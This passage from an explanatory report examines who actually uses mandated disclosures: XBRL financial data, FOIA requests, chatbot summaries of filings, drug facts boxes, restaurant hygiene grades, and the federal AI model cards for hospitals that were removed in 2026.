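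In the year after the rule took effect, bid-ask spreads around 10-K filings widened at companies that had adopted XBRL, relative to others. Trading volume fell, and small trades fell most. Blankespoor, Miller and White conclude that easier data collection may not have narrowed the gap between small and professional investors as intended, at least at first, although the effects seemed to be fading in later years.

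Small professional firms probably benefited most at first. Blankespoor and colleagues cite research in which small institutions traded more, faster and more intelligently after companies began filing in XBRL. Large institutions already had their own technology for extracting the figures, and most individuals lacked the skill to use tagged data. The reform therefore narrowed the gap between small and large institutions but left the public further behind professionals.

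In 2018 the SEC moved to a version called Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the ordinary web page so that people and programs read the same document. The American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption* reports that share prices then reflected financial information faster. That helps the market as a whole, but it doesn't show that individual investors read the filings.

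Publishing data in a machine-readable format helps people who have the tools to process it and a reason to do so. SkyTruth, for example, used the forms on FracFocus on residents' behalf. Fewer organisations have a reason to do the same for small investors free of charge.

### Investment firms that copy each other

Large investment firms must themselves disclose which shares they hold so that clients and regulators can monitor them, but competitors read these disclosures too. *The Proprietary Cost of Disclosure*, an early version of a study by Sean Cao, Kai Du, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang, used the EDGAR logs to identify investment companies that opened a peer's list of holdings, and examined what they bought and sold afterwards. A firm that had viewed the list was significantly more likely to follow the peer's trades, and other information arriving at the same time did not explain this.

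This is more direct evidence than the fracking economists had, since they could not see who had read a recipe.

The copying firms were also selective. *Copycat Skills and Disclosure Costs* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2021), the later version of the paper, found that the trades they copied outperformed the other trades disclosed by the same firms by 5.5% a year. Firms that were more sophisticated and did more research chose better. Although a list of a rival's holdings is simple to read, it takes skill to tell which purchases reflect a good idea.

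The firms being copied lost money, and they lost more when the copier was skilled and when their own strategy took longer to complete. If a fund needs six months to build up a holding, for example, and its first purchases become public after three, copiers can push up the price it pays for the rest. This loss is a proprietary cost of disclosure, measured in returns. It gives some support to companies' complaints about rivals, although here too the copying may spread good ideas to more investors.

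### Public records that businesses request

Many useful records are not on EDGAR. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request documents from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. Congress expected journalists to be among the main users. Kwoka (2016), in *FOIA, Inc*, examined request records from six agencies and found that businesses dominate the requests at some of them.

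The table shows the share of requests that came from businesses in 2013, with typical examples of what they requested. The figures come from the same research, and Kwoka (2022) repeated them in testimony in Oregon.

| Agency | Share from businesses | Records they often wanted |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | 69% | Investigation files, and exhibits whose period of confidentiality had ended |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 75% | Reports of factory inspections |
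| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 79% | Environmental records for a particular property |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 96% | Summaries of bids for government contracts |

The most frequent requesters at the FDA were resellers, which obtain records in bulk and sell access to them. One charged $117 for a single inspection report or $997 for a year's subscription, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship. Merck was the only drug company that filed many requests, and it mostly asked to see what others had been requesting. At the SEC, one reseller accounted for 12% of all requests, and the agency had classed it as news media until Kwoka looked into it.

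Taxpayers cover most of the cost of the FDA's FOIA work. Kwoka's follow-up, *Inside FOIA, Inc* (2016), reports that the agency spent about $33.6 million on it in fiscal year 2013. Commercial requesters made three-quarters of the requests and paid $328,438 in fees, about 1% of that total.

A company does nothing improper by requesting records, and a buyer who checks a site for contamination may protect whoever lives there later. Kwoka worries that bulk requests slow down everyone else's, but the research shows only that they could crowd out journalists and watchdogs. It does not measure how often they do.

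More recent figures look similar. Law Street Media's *Public Right, Private Privilege*, written by a co-creator of a database that tracks such requests, counted those made in May 2024. Seven requesters made 41% of the requests to the SEC. The FDA received 473 requests from commercial organisations and 118 from news media.

Kwoka thinks restricting businesses would not solve the problem and proposes that agencies publish the records people ask for most. The EPA has tried this. About 80% of the requests it received were for the environmental history of a particular address, so it built an online tool that gives those records to anyone who types in the address. A family buying a house can now get records that used to go mainly to consultants, for free and without knowing that FOIA exists.

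Publishing records without waiting for requests won't work everywhere. Some SEC officials wanted to post exhibits on EDGAR automatically once their confidentiality expired, but the agency lacked the resources. The FDA issues 10,000 to 12,000 inspection reports a year, and requesters ask for only 25% to 35% of them. Staff must check each one for trade secrets before release, so publishing them all would take far more work than answering the requests.

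### Chatbots as readers

A language model can read an entire 10-K in seconds and answer questions about it in ordinary words. It may also be able to do some of the integration, which EDGAR and XBRL don't. If that works, the saver in the earlier example no longer needs $4,000 of expert time.

Early results on summaries were encouraging. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes work by Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev, who used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarize the managers' discussion in 10-Ks and transcripts of earnings calls between managers and analysts. The summaries were more informative than the originals. The researchers also measured how "bloated" a disclosure was by how much the model shortened it. More bloated disclosures were associated with slower price adjustment and a wider information gap between investors.

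However, a good summary helps some readers more than others. The same three researchers, with David Kim and Eric So, later asked people to forecast companies' earnings for the next year from either a raw transcript or an AI summary. LeCompte reports in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* that summaries matched to the reader's level of expertise improved accuracy by 18% for financially sophisticated participants and by 7% for unsophisticated ones. The sophisticated participants presumably gained more because they had more knowledge to connect the summary to.

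Studies of real markets give more reason for hope. The accounting researcher Xiumin Martin, in WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), says that ChatGPT appears to be shrinking the gap between institutions and some individual investors. Institutions had used expensive AI tools on call transcripts for years, and ChatGPT gave individuals something similar for free. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study of companies whose detailed, complex filings leave the most for an AI to explain. After ChatGPT's release, investors with an information advantage traded less in these companies' shares, and trading costs fell.

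The market data cannot show who benefited. Trading costs would also fall if small professional firms had caught up with large ones while the public gained nothing, and the XBRL episode makes that plausible. Finding out who benefited would require knowing who used a chatbot and how their investments performed.

Experiments that observe individuals directly have found mixed effects. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, 374 people made investment decisions online with a chatbot, a keyword search engine or no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it, which is probably good for people who would otherwise leave their savings in cash. But the chatbot also strengthened their habit of looking for confirmation of their existing views. An experiment by Croom, cited in *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), found that a generative AI assistant raised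 investors' confidence in their information advantage more than it improved their judgement. An investor who trades more because of that confidence could end up worse off than if she had read nothing.

Chatbots can also fail in ways that a lay reader would struggle to notice. A model may find a particular footnote almost every time it is asked to, yet give that footnote no weight in its overall opinion of the company. *Reading Is Not Using* therefore treats finding information and using it as separate abilities. Summaries can also leave out something that matters. To test for this, *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) gives a model either a company's disclosure or a compressed summary of it, and asks it to estimate, from that text alone, the chances that the shares will lose more than 5% over the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or land in between. If the summary has kept everything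 that matters, the two sets of estimates should be about the same. A saver can't easily run this check herself, because she asked for a summary to avoid reading the full document.

Companies also adapt their filings to machine readers. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that firms expecting more machine downloads made their filings easier for software to process. These firms also avoided words that algorithms score as negative, a change the researchers trace to Loughran and McDonald's publication of a list of such words in 2011. Modern language models do much more than count words, but a company can test its draft on the same chatbot its investors will use.

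AI tools have probably made lay readers better informed, and newer models should do better than the ones in the early experiments. The tools are less likely to have closed the gap with professionals, who have the same tools and know what to ask.

### Do small investors need to read at all?

Economists have a good reply to most of these worries. When professionals read a filing and find bad news, they sell, and the price falls. An individual who buys the next day pays the lower price, even if she has never heard of EDGAR. If she buys an index fund, which holds shares in companies across the market, she relies on other people's reading for every company in it. On this view, nine requests for a 10-K may be enough if they come from professionals who trade on what they read.

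In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described an inherent limit to this argument. If prices fully reflected a filing the instant it appeared, the fund that spent $4,000 on reading it would earn nothing from what it learned. The fund would stop reading, and the information would never reach the price. Prices must therefore stay slightly wrong for long enough that readers can profit at the expense of the people on the other side of their trades.

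Prices can also stay wrong for months. Cohen and colleagues compared the wording of American companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with that of each company's reports from the year before. When a company substantially changed its text, the news was usually bad, yet its share price hardly moved on the day of filing. An investor who bought shares in companies whose reports changed little and bet against those whose reports changed a lot would have earned up to 7% a year more than ordinary measures of risk can explain.

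One example is Baxter, a maker of medical equipment. Its February 2010 report warned of "substantial" further charges for its Colleague drug pump, while the previous year's report had mentioned only possible charges. The 2010 report also referred to recalls 50% more often. The shares did not react. In late April The New York Times reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, a recall followed in early May, and the shares lost more than 20% in about two weeks. Anyone who bought in March trusting the market price had overpaid, although the warning was already public. Software can now compare two years' reports in seconds, so a delay like this may be shorter today.

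Professional investors' trading corrects the prices of the shares in an index fund but not the fund's fee, so even index fund buyers have to read fund documents to compare fees. Blankespoor and colleagues cite evidence that small investors often fail to choose the cheapest of several identical index funds, because the documents are hard to process.

Outside finance, there is often no market price through which experts' knowledge can benefit non-experts. Suppose an expert reads the documentation of a hospital's predictive model and finds that it misses sepsis in older patients. She cannot sell the model short, and her knowledge alone changes nothing that an older patient sees. The patient benefits only if the expert tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper, and one of them acts. The same is true of a job applicant scored by software or a family downstream of a gas well. A fund shares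 what it has read by trading on it, but experts in these other cases have to pass it on deliberately, and someone usually has to pay for that work.

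## Drug facts boxes and restaurant grades: short formats tested on the public

An expert who has read a technical record can pass on what she learned in a short, standard label that a lay person can read in a minute. Researchers have closely studied two such labels in America: a one-page table about medicines and a letter grade for restaurant kitchens. The table did well in experiments but is not yet a standard part of American drug labelling. The letter grade spread to nearly 30 places around the world, helped by evidence of a health benefit that later research could not confirm.

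### A one-page table for a medicine

American drug companies advertise prescription medicines directly to the public, and their printed ads come with a "brief summary", a dense block of text about risks. According to Dartmouth Medicine (2009), Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School complained that the ads contain plenty about side effects but little data on how well a drug works. Their replacement, the drug facts box, is a one-page table of clinical trial results that shows, in adjacent columns, what happened to people who took the drug and to people who didn't.

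An invented drug shows why both columns matter. Suppose an ad says that the drug "halves the risk of a heart attack". The trial behind the ad followed 2,000 people for five years and found this:

| Over five years | 1,000 people on a dummy pill | 1,000 people on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Had a heart attack | 20 | 10 |
| Had muscle pain | 30 | 50 |

The ad is accurate, because the risk fell from 2% to 1%, a relative reduction of 50%. The absolute reduction is one percentage point. If a hundred people took the drug for five years, one would avoid a heart attack and two would get muscle pain from it. A drug that cut the risk from 40% to 20% would also "halve the risk", but it would spare 20 people in every hundred a heart attack. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work* compares this to a half-price sale, which saves a shopper a lot on a television but only a few cents on gum.

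The dummy-pill column also helps readers judge a drug's harms. Someone who learns only that 5% of users had muscle pain may blame the drug for all 50 cases per 1,000 users, although about 30 would have happened without it.

### Two trials of the box

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009. The trial of heartburn drugs had 231 participants and the trial of heart drugs had 219, all aged 35 to 70, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. Each person received printed ads for two medicines, with either the usual brief summaries or drug facts boxes. Participants then answered questions by mail about how well the drugs worked, their side effects and which was the better choice.

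The heart drugs were a statin, which lowers cholesterol, and the blood thinner Plavix, according to KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers*. The researchers gave the drugs made-up names but used real data. Among people with the box, 72% correctly stated how much the cholesterol drug, "Concor", reduced heart attack risk. Only 9% of the control group did, according to Dartmouth Medicine, and 65% of that group overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. For the invented drug above, a tenfold overestimate would mean believing that it prevents 100 heart attacks per 1,000 people, when only 20 would have happened without it.

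The box also affected which drug people preferred. HCPLive reports the researchers as saying that most people who had the data chose correctly, but that without it "most control participants made the wrong choice".

The gap in understanding is far too large to be chance. But the box was easier to read than the ads and also contained figures on benefit that ads usually lack, so the trials can't show how much of the improvement came from the layout. The choices were also hypothetical, and the trials didn't track which drugs participants went on to buy. The inventors of the box ran both trials, though a later randomised survey, *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects*, tested versions of it against standard leaflets and found that people understood side effects better with the new versions.

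A clear table can make a manufacturer's drug look bad. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. When researchers combined the drug's two main trials, patients who took it did no better than those on a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning. The box lists that result next to the rates of serious harms, including brain swelling and bleeding. Few companies would publish such a table voluntarily, so someone else has to write it or require it.

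### What the regulator did

The Dartmouth researchers wanted staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to write the boxes and keep them up to date, according to MM+M (2009), a trade magazine for medical marketers. The agency's reviewers already study a drug's trials before approving it, so they could have integrated the evidence once for all patients. The team was working with the FDA that year to put boxes on print ads and package inserts. In 2014 Schwartz and Woloshin were still hoping to get them into electronic medical records, where a doctor and patient could look at the figures before choosing a drug.

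The FDA had been trying to improve patient leaflets for much longer. In 1980 it proposed making them compulsory, but the incoming Reagan administration withdrew the rule, according to Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule*. In May 2023 the agency proposed a one-page sheet called Patient Medication Information. The sheet is meant to help patients understand their medicines and take them as prescribed, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA proposes long-awaited patient medication information rule* (2023). The FDA's proposed rule, *Medication Guides*, would require manufacturers to write the sheets.

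In 2026 pharmacies were still handing out the older Medication Guides, which the FDA requires for some drugs. PolicyRisk's *Drug Warning Labels*, a digest of a 2026 FDA notice, gives the agency's estimate of about 506 million guides a year. At three minutes each, that takes 25 million hours of pharmacy time. A Reagan-Udall Foundation report (2026) linked to an FDA commitment still describes communication failures between the doctor's office and the first dose, which can lead to medication errors and dangerous drug interactions.

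### Letter grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and inspectors began issuing the cards in January 1998. An inspector starts at 100 and takes off points for each violation, for example five for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earns an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. For scores below 70, the card shows the number instead of a letter.

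Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurant revenues and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of grade cards. They found that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points on average. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

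That last result made restaurant grades the model for simple disclosure. *Full Disclosure*, by Fung, Graham and Weil, used them as its leading example, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider at first treated them as a promising exception to the general failure of disclosure. Later researchers found that officials or commentators had cited the health finding in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting grades elsewhere.

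### The salmonella outbreak

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, was part of a team designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding King County. The team planned to measure hospital admissions but calculated that these varied too much for the trial to detect even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), whereas Jin and Leslie's records covered only 1995 to 1999. They also added laboratory-confirmed cases. Los Angeles averaged 1,701 confirmed cases of salmonella a year, compared with 213 hospital admissions.

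The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California in the mid-1990s. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

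Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. They still found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also found a fault in the model. Jin and Leslie had wanted to separate the effect of grades from general changes in hospital use, so they included other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. The estimate should then be

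(F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere)

where F is the change in admissions for foodborne illness and D is the change for other digestive disorders. The changes are in logarithms, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%. With the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere", the two versions of the calculation look like this:

| Version | F, Los Angeles | F, elsewhere | D, Los Angeles | D, elsewhere | Estimated effect |
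|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Leslie's model | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Corrected model | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) Foodborne illness was falling elsewhere while other digestive disorders were rising, but the original model used one average, −0.05, for both. This made Los Angeles look unusual, although it was following the same pattern as its neighbours.

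Correcting the formula alone did not remove the result. With all of California as the comparison, compulsory grades still seemed to reduce admissions by about 18% in the original period. The effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero once the team also counted campylobacter, a very common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal. They maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agree that the fall is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant. It would also be odd if grades helped Orange County more than Los Angeles. The outbreak is the better explanation,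 and the 20% figure should no longer count as evidence that grades prevent illness.

Losing that figure also weakens the evidence on inspection scores, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine. Jin and Leslie had recognised that scores might rise because inspectors became more lenient, and they used the hospital data to argue that kitchens had become cleaner. Without that support, the higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. A change to the scoring form in July 1997 had already raised scores by about eight points, nearly twice the effect of the grades, presumably without making kitchens cleaner.

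### What inspectors do to a grade

A restaurant in Los Angeles with food at the wrong temperature and badly washed utensils loses ten points and gets an A. If the inspector also records a dirty toilet, the score drops to 88 and the restaurant gets a B. By Jin and Leslie's estimates, an A rather than a B is worth about $13,000 a year to an average restaurant, and which grade it gets may depend on who did the inspection.

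In King County, Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food protection programme, sent pairs of inspectors into the same restaurants to score them independently. The inspectors saw identical conditions but disagreed nearly 60% of the time. They had to apply rules modelled on a federal food code of almost 800 pages, and they differed over what the rules meant and how serious problems were.

New York had a similar difficulty. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its later cleanliness. The city's scoring system was unusually complicated, with possible violations adding up to 1,286 points. Grading also took inspectors away from the riskiest restaurants, because they had to reinspect lower-risk ones to settle their grades.

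San Diego's scores were more consistent, but nearly every restaurant got an A. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. Inspectors gave 703 restaurants exactly 90 points, the lowest score that earns an A, and gave only two restaurants 89. An official told NBC San Diego that an A is not like a school grade and just shows that a restaurant met the standard. An A can reasonably certify that, but it doesn't help a diner choose between two restaurants that both have one.

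Los Angeles restaurant scores show the same bunching at 90, and *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment* (Makofske, 2025) studies how it arises. Inspectors there can record some violations as either two or four points, depending on severity. In 2017 the county added a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. The penalty put the letter grade at risk in some inspections but not in other, very similar ones. Where it did, inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction. The inspectors who did this most were otherwise among the stricter ones, so replacing lenient staff would not solve the problem.

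Training can reduce the disagreement. In the King County experiment, half the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks working alongside a randomly chosen colleague and comparing results. They recorded 17% to 19% more violations, mostly because inspectors who had rarely cited any began to do so. The differences between inspectors also narrowed. The county made the practice permanent, and it launched its public rating system in January 2017, according to *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017).

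### When a short label works

A label that people read in a minute seems to need an agreed measure, a reliable number and a choice the reader is about to make.

Doctors broadly agree on what a heart attack is, so a drug facts box can report how many occurred, but there is less agreement about what makes a kitchen an A. In Louisville a score of 85 could earn an A while 84 earned a C, and the city had lowered the threshold for an A twice in 2011. In Los Angeles 84 is a B, so a visitor from there would misread a Louisville C.

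Restaurant grades are well timed because diners see the card at the door, when they can still go elsewhere. Showing the same information where people choose can also work online. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. Patients often see a drug's leaflet only after their doctor has chosen the drug, so the Dartmouth team wanted the drug facts box in medical records.

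The drug facts box is easier to trust than a restaurant grade because its numbers come from controlled trials. To make grades more reliable, Ho proposes simplifying the inspection as well as the sign, because inspectors also struggle with too much detail. He would also publish the full inspection records in machine-readable form so that newspapers and websites could check the letter grades and build better summaries.

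Few AI systems meet all three conditions. Transcription software probably comes closest, because buyers can compare errors per hundred words, if the test included voices like theirs. A sepsis model also has countable results, such as missed cases and false alarms, but the hospital chooses the model, so a label would help its staff more than its patients. Job applicants rarely choose the software that scores them. A general chatbot has no single agreed measure, since one grade would have to average its coding with its medical advice. Developers also update their models, while an approved pill stays much the same, so even a good number would need a date and a new test after each major change.

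## AI model cards in American hospitals, required in 2025 and dropped in 2026

Since January 2025, federal rules have required companies that sell certified medical-record software to provide a model card for each predictive tool they supply with it. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026. Federal officials concluded that doctors and nurses were not using the cards. Some objectors replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software.

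### A sepsis alert and its card

Hospital software can run predictive models on the test results, vital signs, medicines and notes in a patient's electronic health record. One model may estimate which patients will return to hospital soon after going home, and another which will miss an appointment. A sepsis alert uses temperature, heart rate, blood tests and other entries to score a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. It warns the nurse when the score passes a threshold, but the nurse cannot tell from the warning how often such warnings are right.

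The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has certified health record software since 2010. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use it, according to the California Department of Justice (2026).

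In January 2024 ONC published a rule called HTI-1, which added model cards to the certification requirements. Each card had to cover 31 items, which ONC called source attributes. ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide for developers, sorts them into nine groups. The table applies them to an invented sepsis alert. Its last column shows how many items in each group a developer could mark as not available.

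| Group | Items | What the sepsis card might contain | Could be "not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built the alert, who paid for it, and what its risk score predicts | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | For ward nurses treating adults; prompts a check and does not replace a diagnosis | 0 |
| Cautions | 2 | Not for children; more false alarms after surgery | 0 |
| Development data | 4 | Which patients the developer left out, whether the model uses race, sex or age, and how relevant the data are to the hospitals that will use it | 0 |
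| Fairness process | 2 | What the developer did to find and reduce bias | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the alert on data from elsewhere, where, on whom and how | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Cases caught and false alarms, in the developer's data and elsewhere; any studies of deaths or length of stay | 3 |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone rechecks the alert, and its results at the buyer's own hospital | 2 |
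| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the model and corrects problems | 2 |

A developer could therefore comply fully with the rule while leaving 11 of the 31 items empty, including every result from outside its own data. The card might then contain no evidence that the alert worked at another hospital.

A hypothetical example shows why that gap matters. The alert catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. At the hospital where the developer tested it, 50 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, so the alert catches 40 of them and raises 95 false alarms. About three in ten warnings are right. At a smaller hospital, only 10 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. The same alert catches eight of them and raises 99 false alarms, so about one warning in 13 is right. Its error rates are the same at both hospitals, but nurses at the second have much more reason to ignore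 it.

The rule required the software to let chosen staff edit the card's attributes and add new ones, so a hospital could fill the gap by recording its own results.

### What each reader could do with it

A nurse who gets a warning has a few minutes at most and cannot change the model. The card's cautions could help her. For example, if the card mentions false alarms after surgery and her patient has just had an operation, she might check for other explanations while she orders tests. She has little use for the funding source or the update schedule. The most useful number for her is the share of warnings on her ward that turn out to be right, and a hospital could print that on the warning.

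A procurement officer reads the model cards before the hospital signs a contract, so she can compare two competing alerts by their developers' answers to the same 31 questions. If one developer has had an outside group test its alert at several hospitals and the other has marked external validation "not available", she can ask the second developer for a test or a lower price. She can also write the promised monitoring into the contract.

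A safety committee, typically made up of doctors, nurses and technical staff, can use the card before and after the hospital switches the alert on. It can compare the developer's figures with the hospital's own false alarms and missed cases. If the alert does worse than promised, the committee can raise the threshold, limit the alert to certain wards or turn it off.

Patients, the outsiders in this case, had no right under the rule to see the cards and depended on hospital staff to use them.

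The rule did not clearly make bedside staff the main audience. It required access for "a limited set of identified users", so a developer could comply without showing the card to every nurse. Guidance from the time also points to institutional readers. In *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, AHIMA, a professional association for health-records staff, expected organisations to use the attributes to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The federal card drew partly on a label that a Duke University team first made for its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. ONC cited that label several times in HTI-1, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

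### Why ONC removed the cards

ONC released a second rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. It removes the source attributes and a related requirement that developers analyse and reduce their tools' risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revised seven, including the one containing the model cards, and left 39 unchanged. ONC had proposed removing 34. It abandoned many of its planned cuts, including some to privacy and security requirements, but still removed the model card requirement.

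Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary critical of the change, summarises ONC's final reasons for dropping the requirement: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

ONC had given a longer version of the argument in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's journal of rules, when it proposed the change in December 2025:

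- **Use.** Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background for the attributes. ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited an attribute.
- **Benefits.** In HTI-1, ONC had forecast that hospitals would choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. It now understood that the forecast benefits were not appearing.
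- **Uneven treatment.** The requirements applied to certified record software but not to many other companies selling similar AI to hospitals, and ONC lacked the power to cover them all.
- **Burden.** Developers had told ONC that the requirements were costly and held back innovation.

President Trump had also ordered agencies to review actions taken under the Biden administration's AI order, which he had revoked. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before the Biden order, but said the two had similar aims.

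The complaint about uneven treatment has some merit. A hospital could buy one sepsis alert with a model card from its health records vendor, and another from a start-up that did not have to provide one. But that is also an argument for extending the requirement, which would have taken a new law or action by another agency.

### How good is the evidence on use?

ONC's claim about clinicians rests on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, the trade group for companies that make electronic health records. In it, the group suggested requirements for ONC to drop. Its members had to pay for the cards and had less than four months' experience of them in use. They may still be right, since few nurses are likely to stop during a shift to read about a model's training data, and workers who received chemical safety sheets often did not understand them. But ONC cites no count of how many people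 opened a card to support its claim.

In the same proposal, ONC did cite counts for another feature, a function for checking medication lists. It reported that customers of Epic, one of the largest electronic health record companies, had reconciled 66 million medications, as evidence that clinicians used the function. That figure came from tests of certified products in real use. The same testing requirement applied to products with model cards, so ONC could have asked developers how often users opened the cards and which users did.

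ONC's argument was stronger when it considered more than bedside care. Its statement about use included administrators, and it looked for signs that hospitals had removed poor algorithms or tested tools on their own patients, decisions that committees make. It found no public evidence of either.

That absence is weak evidence after one year, because hospital committees do not usually publish their minutes and researchers need time to collect and publish data. An outsider would probably have seen almost nothing by December 2025, whether committees were studying the cards closely or ignoring them. One year is also too short to test the sepsis forecast. ONC had expected savings over ten years as hospitals moved to better models, and a hospital can take more than a year to compare products, sign a contract and install a new model.

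### The opposing comments

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some commenters said the cards' real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many told the California Department of Justice that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built the models, because vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

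These answers show that hospitals lacked information, but not that the federal cards supplied it. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards did, and Bonta does not say in his letter how many hospitals used them. A survey he cites by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, does not measure use either. About 90% of its more than 150 respondents called AI transparency important, but people often say that about documents they never read. Bonta also points out that 36 health systems had adopted the coalition's own model cards. This is better evidence of demand because adopting the cards took some effort, but it also suggests that some hospitals will get cards without a federal rule.

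Bonta's strongest argument concerns discrimination law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health providers to discriminate, and its regulations require them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. Under HTI-1, the developer had to list many of these inputs on the card. A compliance officer could look them up once, when the hospital adopted the tool, and no clinician would need to see them. ONC cites the nondiscrimination rule as a reason the cards are unnecessary, but that rule makes the hospital responsible for identifying such tools, and the hospital often depends on the developer for the information it needs.

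Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left for those tools.

A list of inputs can also mislead an inexperienced reader. Bonta's letter describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to cost less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Removing race from a model's inputs does not fix this kind of error. A committee member who read on a card that the score was based on cost might have spotted the problem, but one who checked only whether the model used race could have been falsely reassured.

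### Does a card need many readers?

The number of people who open a card is a poor measure of its value, because a few of them may make decisions for everyone else. In a hypothetical hospital with 800 nurses and a six-person safety committee, the committee reads the sepsis card, sees that nobody has tested the alert elsewhere, and asks for a trial in which the software records its warnings without showing them to staff. Only one warning in 13 proves right, so the committee rejects the alert. Only six people have opened the card, none of them nurses, but it has affected the care of every patient in the hospital.

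By ONC's reasoning about bedside use, the mortgage-lending data that community groups used and borrowers mostly ignored would also have looked like a failure.

Hospital committees may have used the cards this way, but the evidence is limited. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centres, lists the source attributes as a required item when a centre considers a clinical AI tool. It also reports that the rule led several major centres to adopt the model-card standard. However, these are large institutions with specialist staff, and a written checklist does not prove that anyone read the answers carefully.

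To test whether the cards helped, researchers could ask a sample of hospitals how many tools they had rejected, delayed or restricted because of a card, and then compare the performance of the tools they kept with that of tools at hospitals that had not used the cards. They could also count how many cards listed external validation as "not available". If nearly all did, the cards would have been of limited use even to an expert committee, and the remedy would have been to require external validation.

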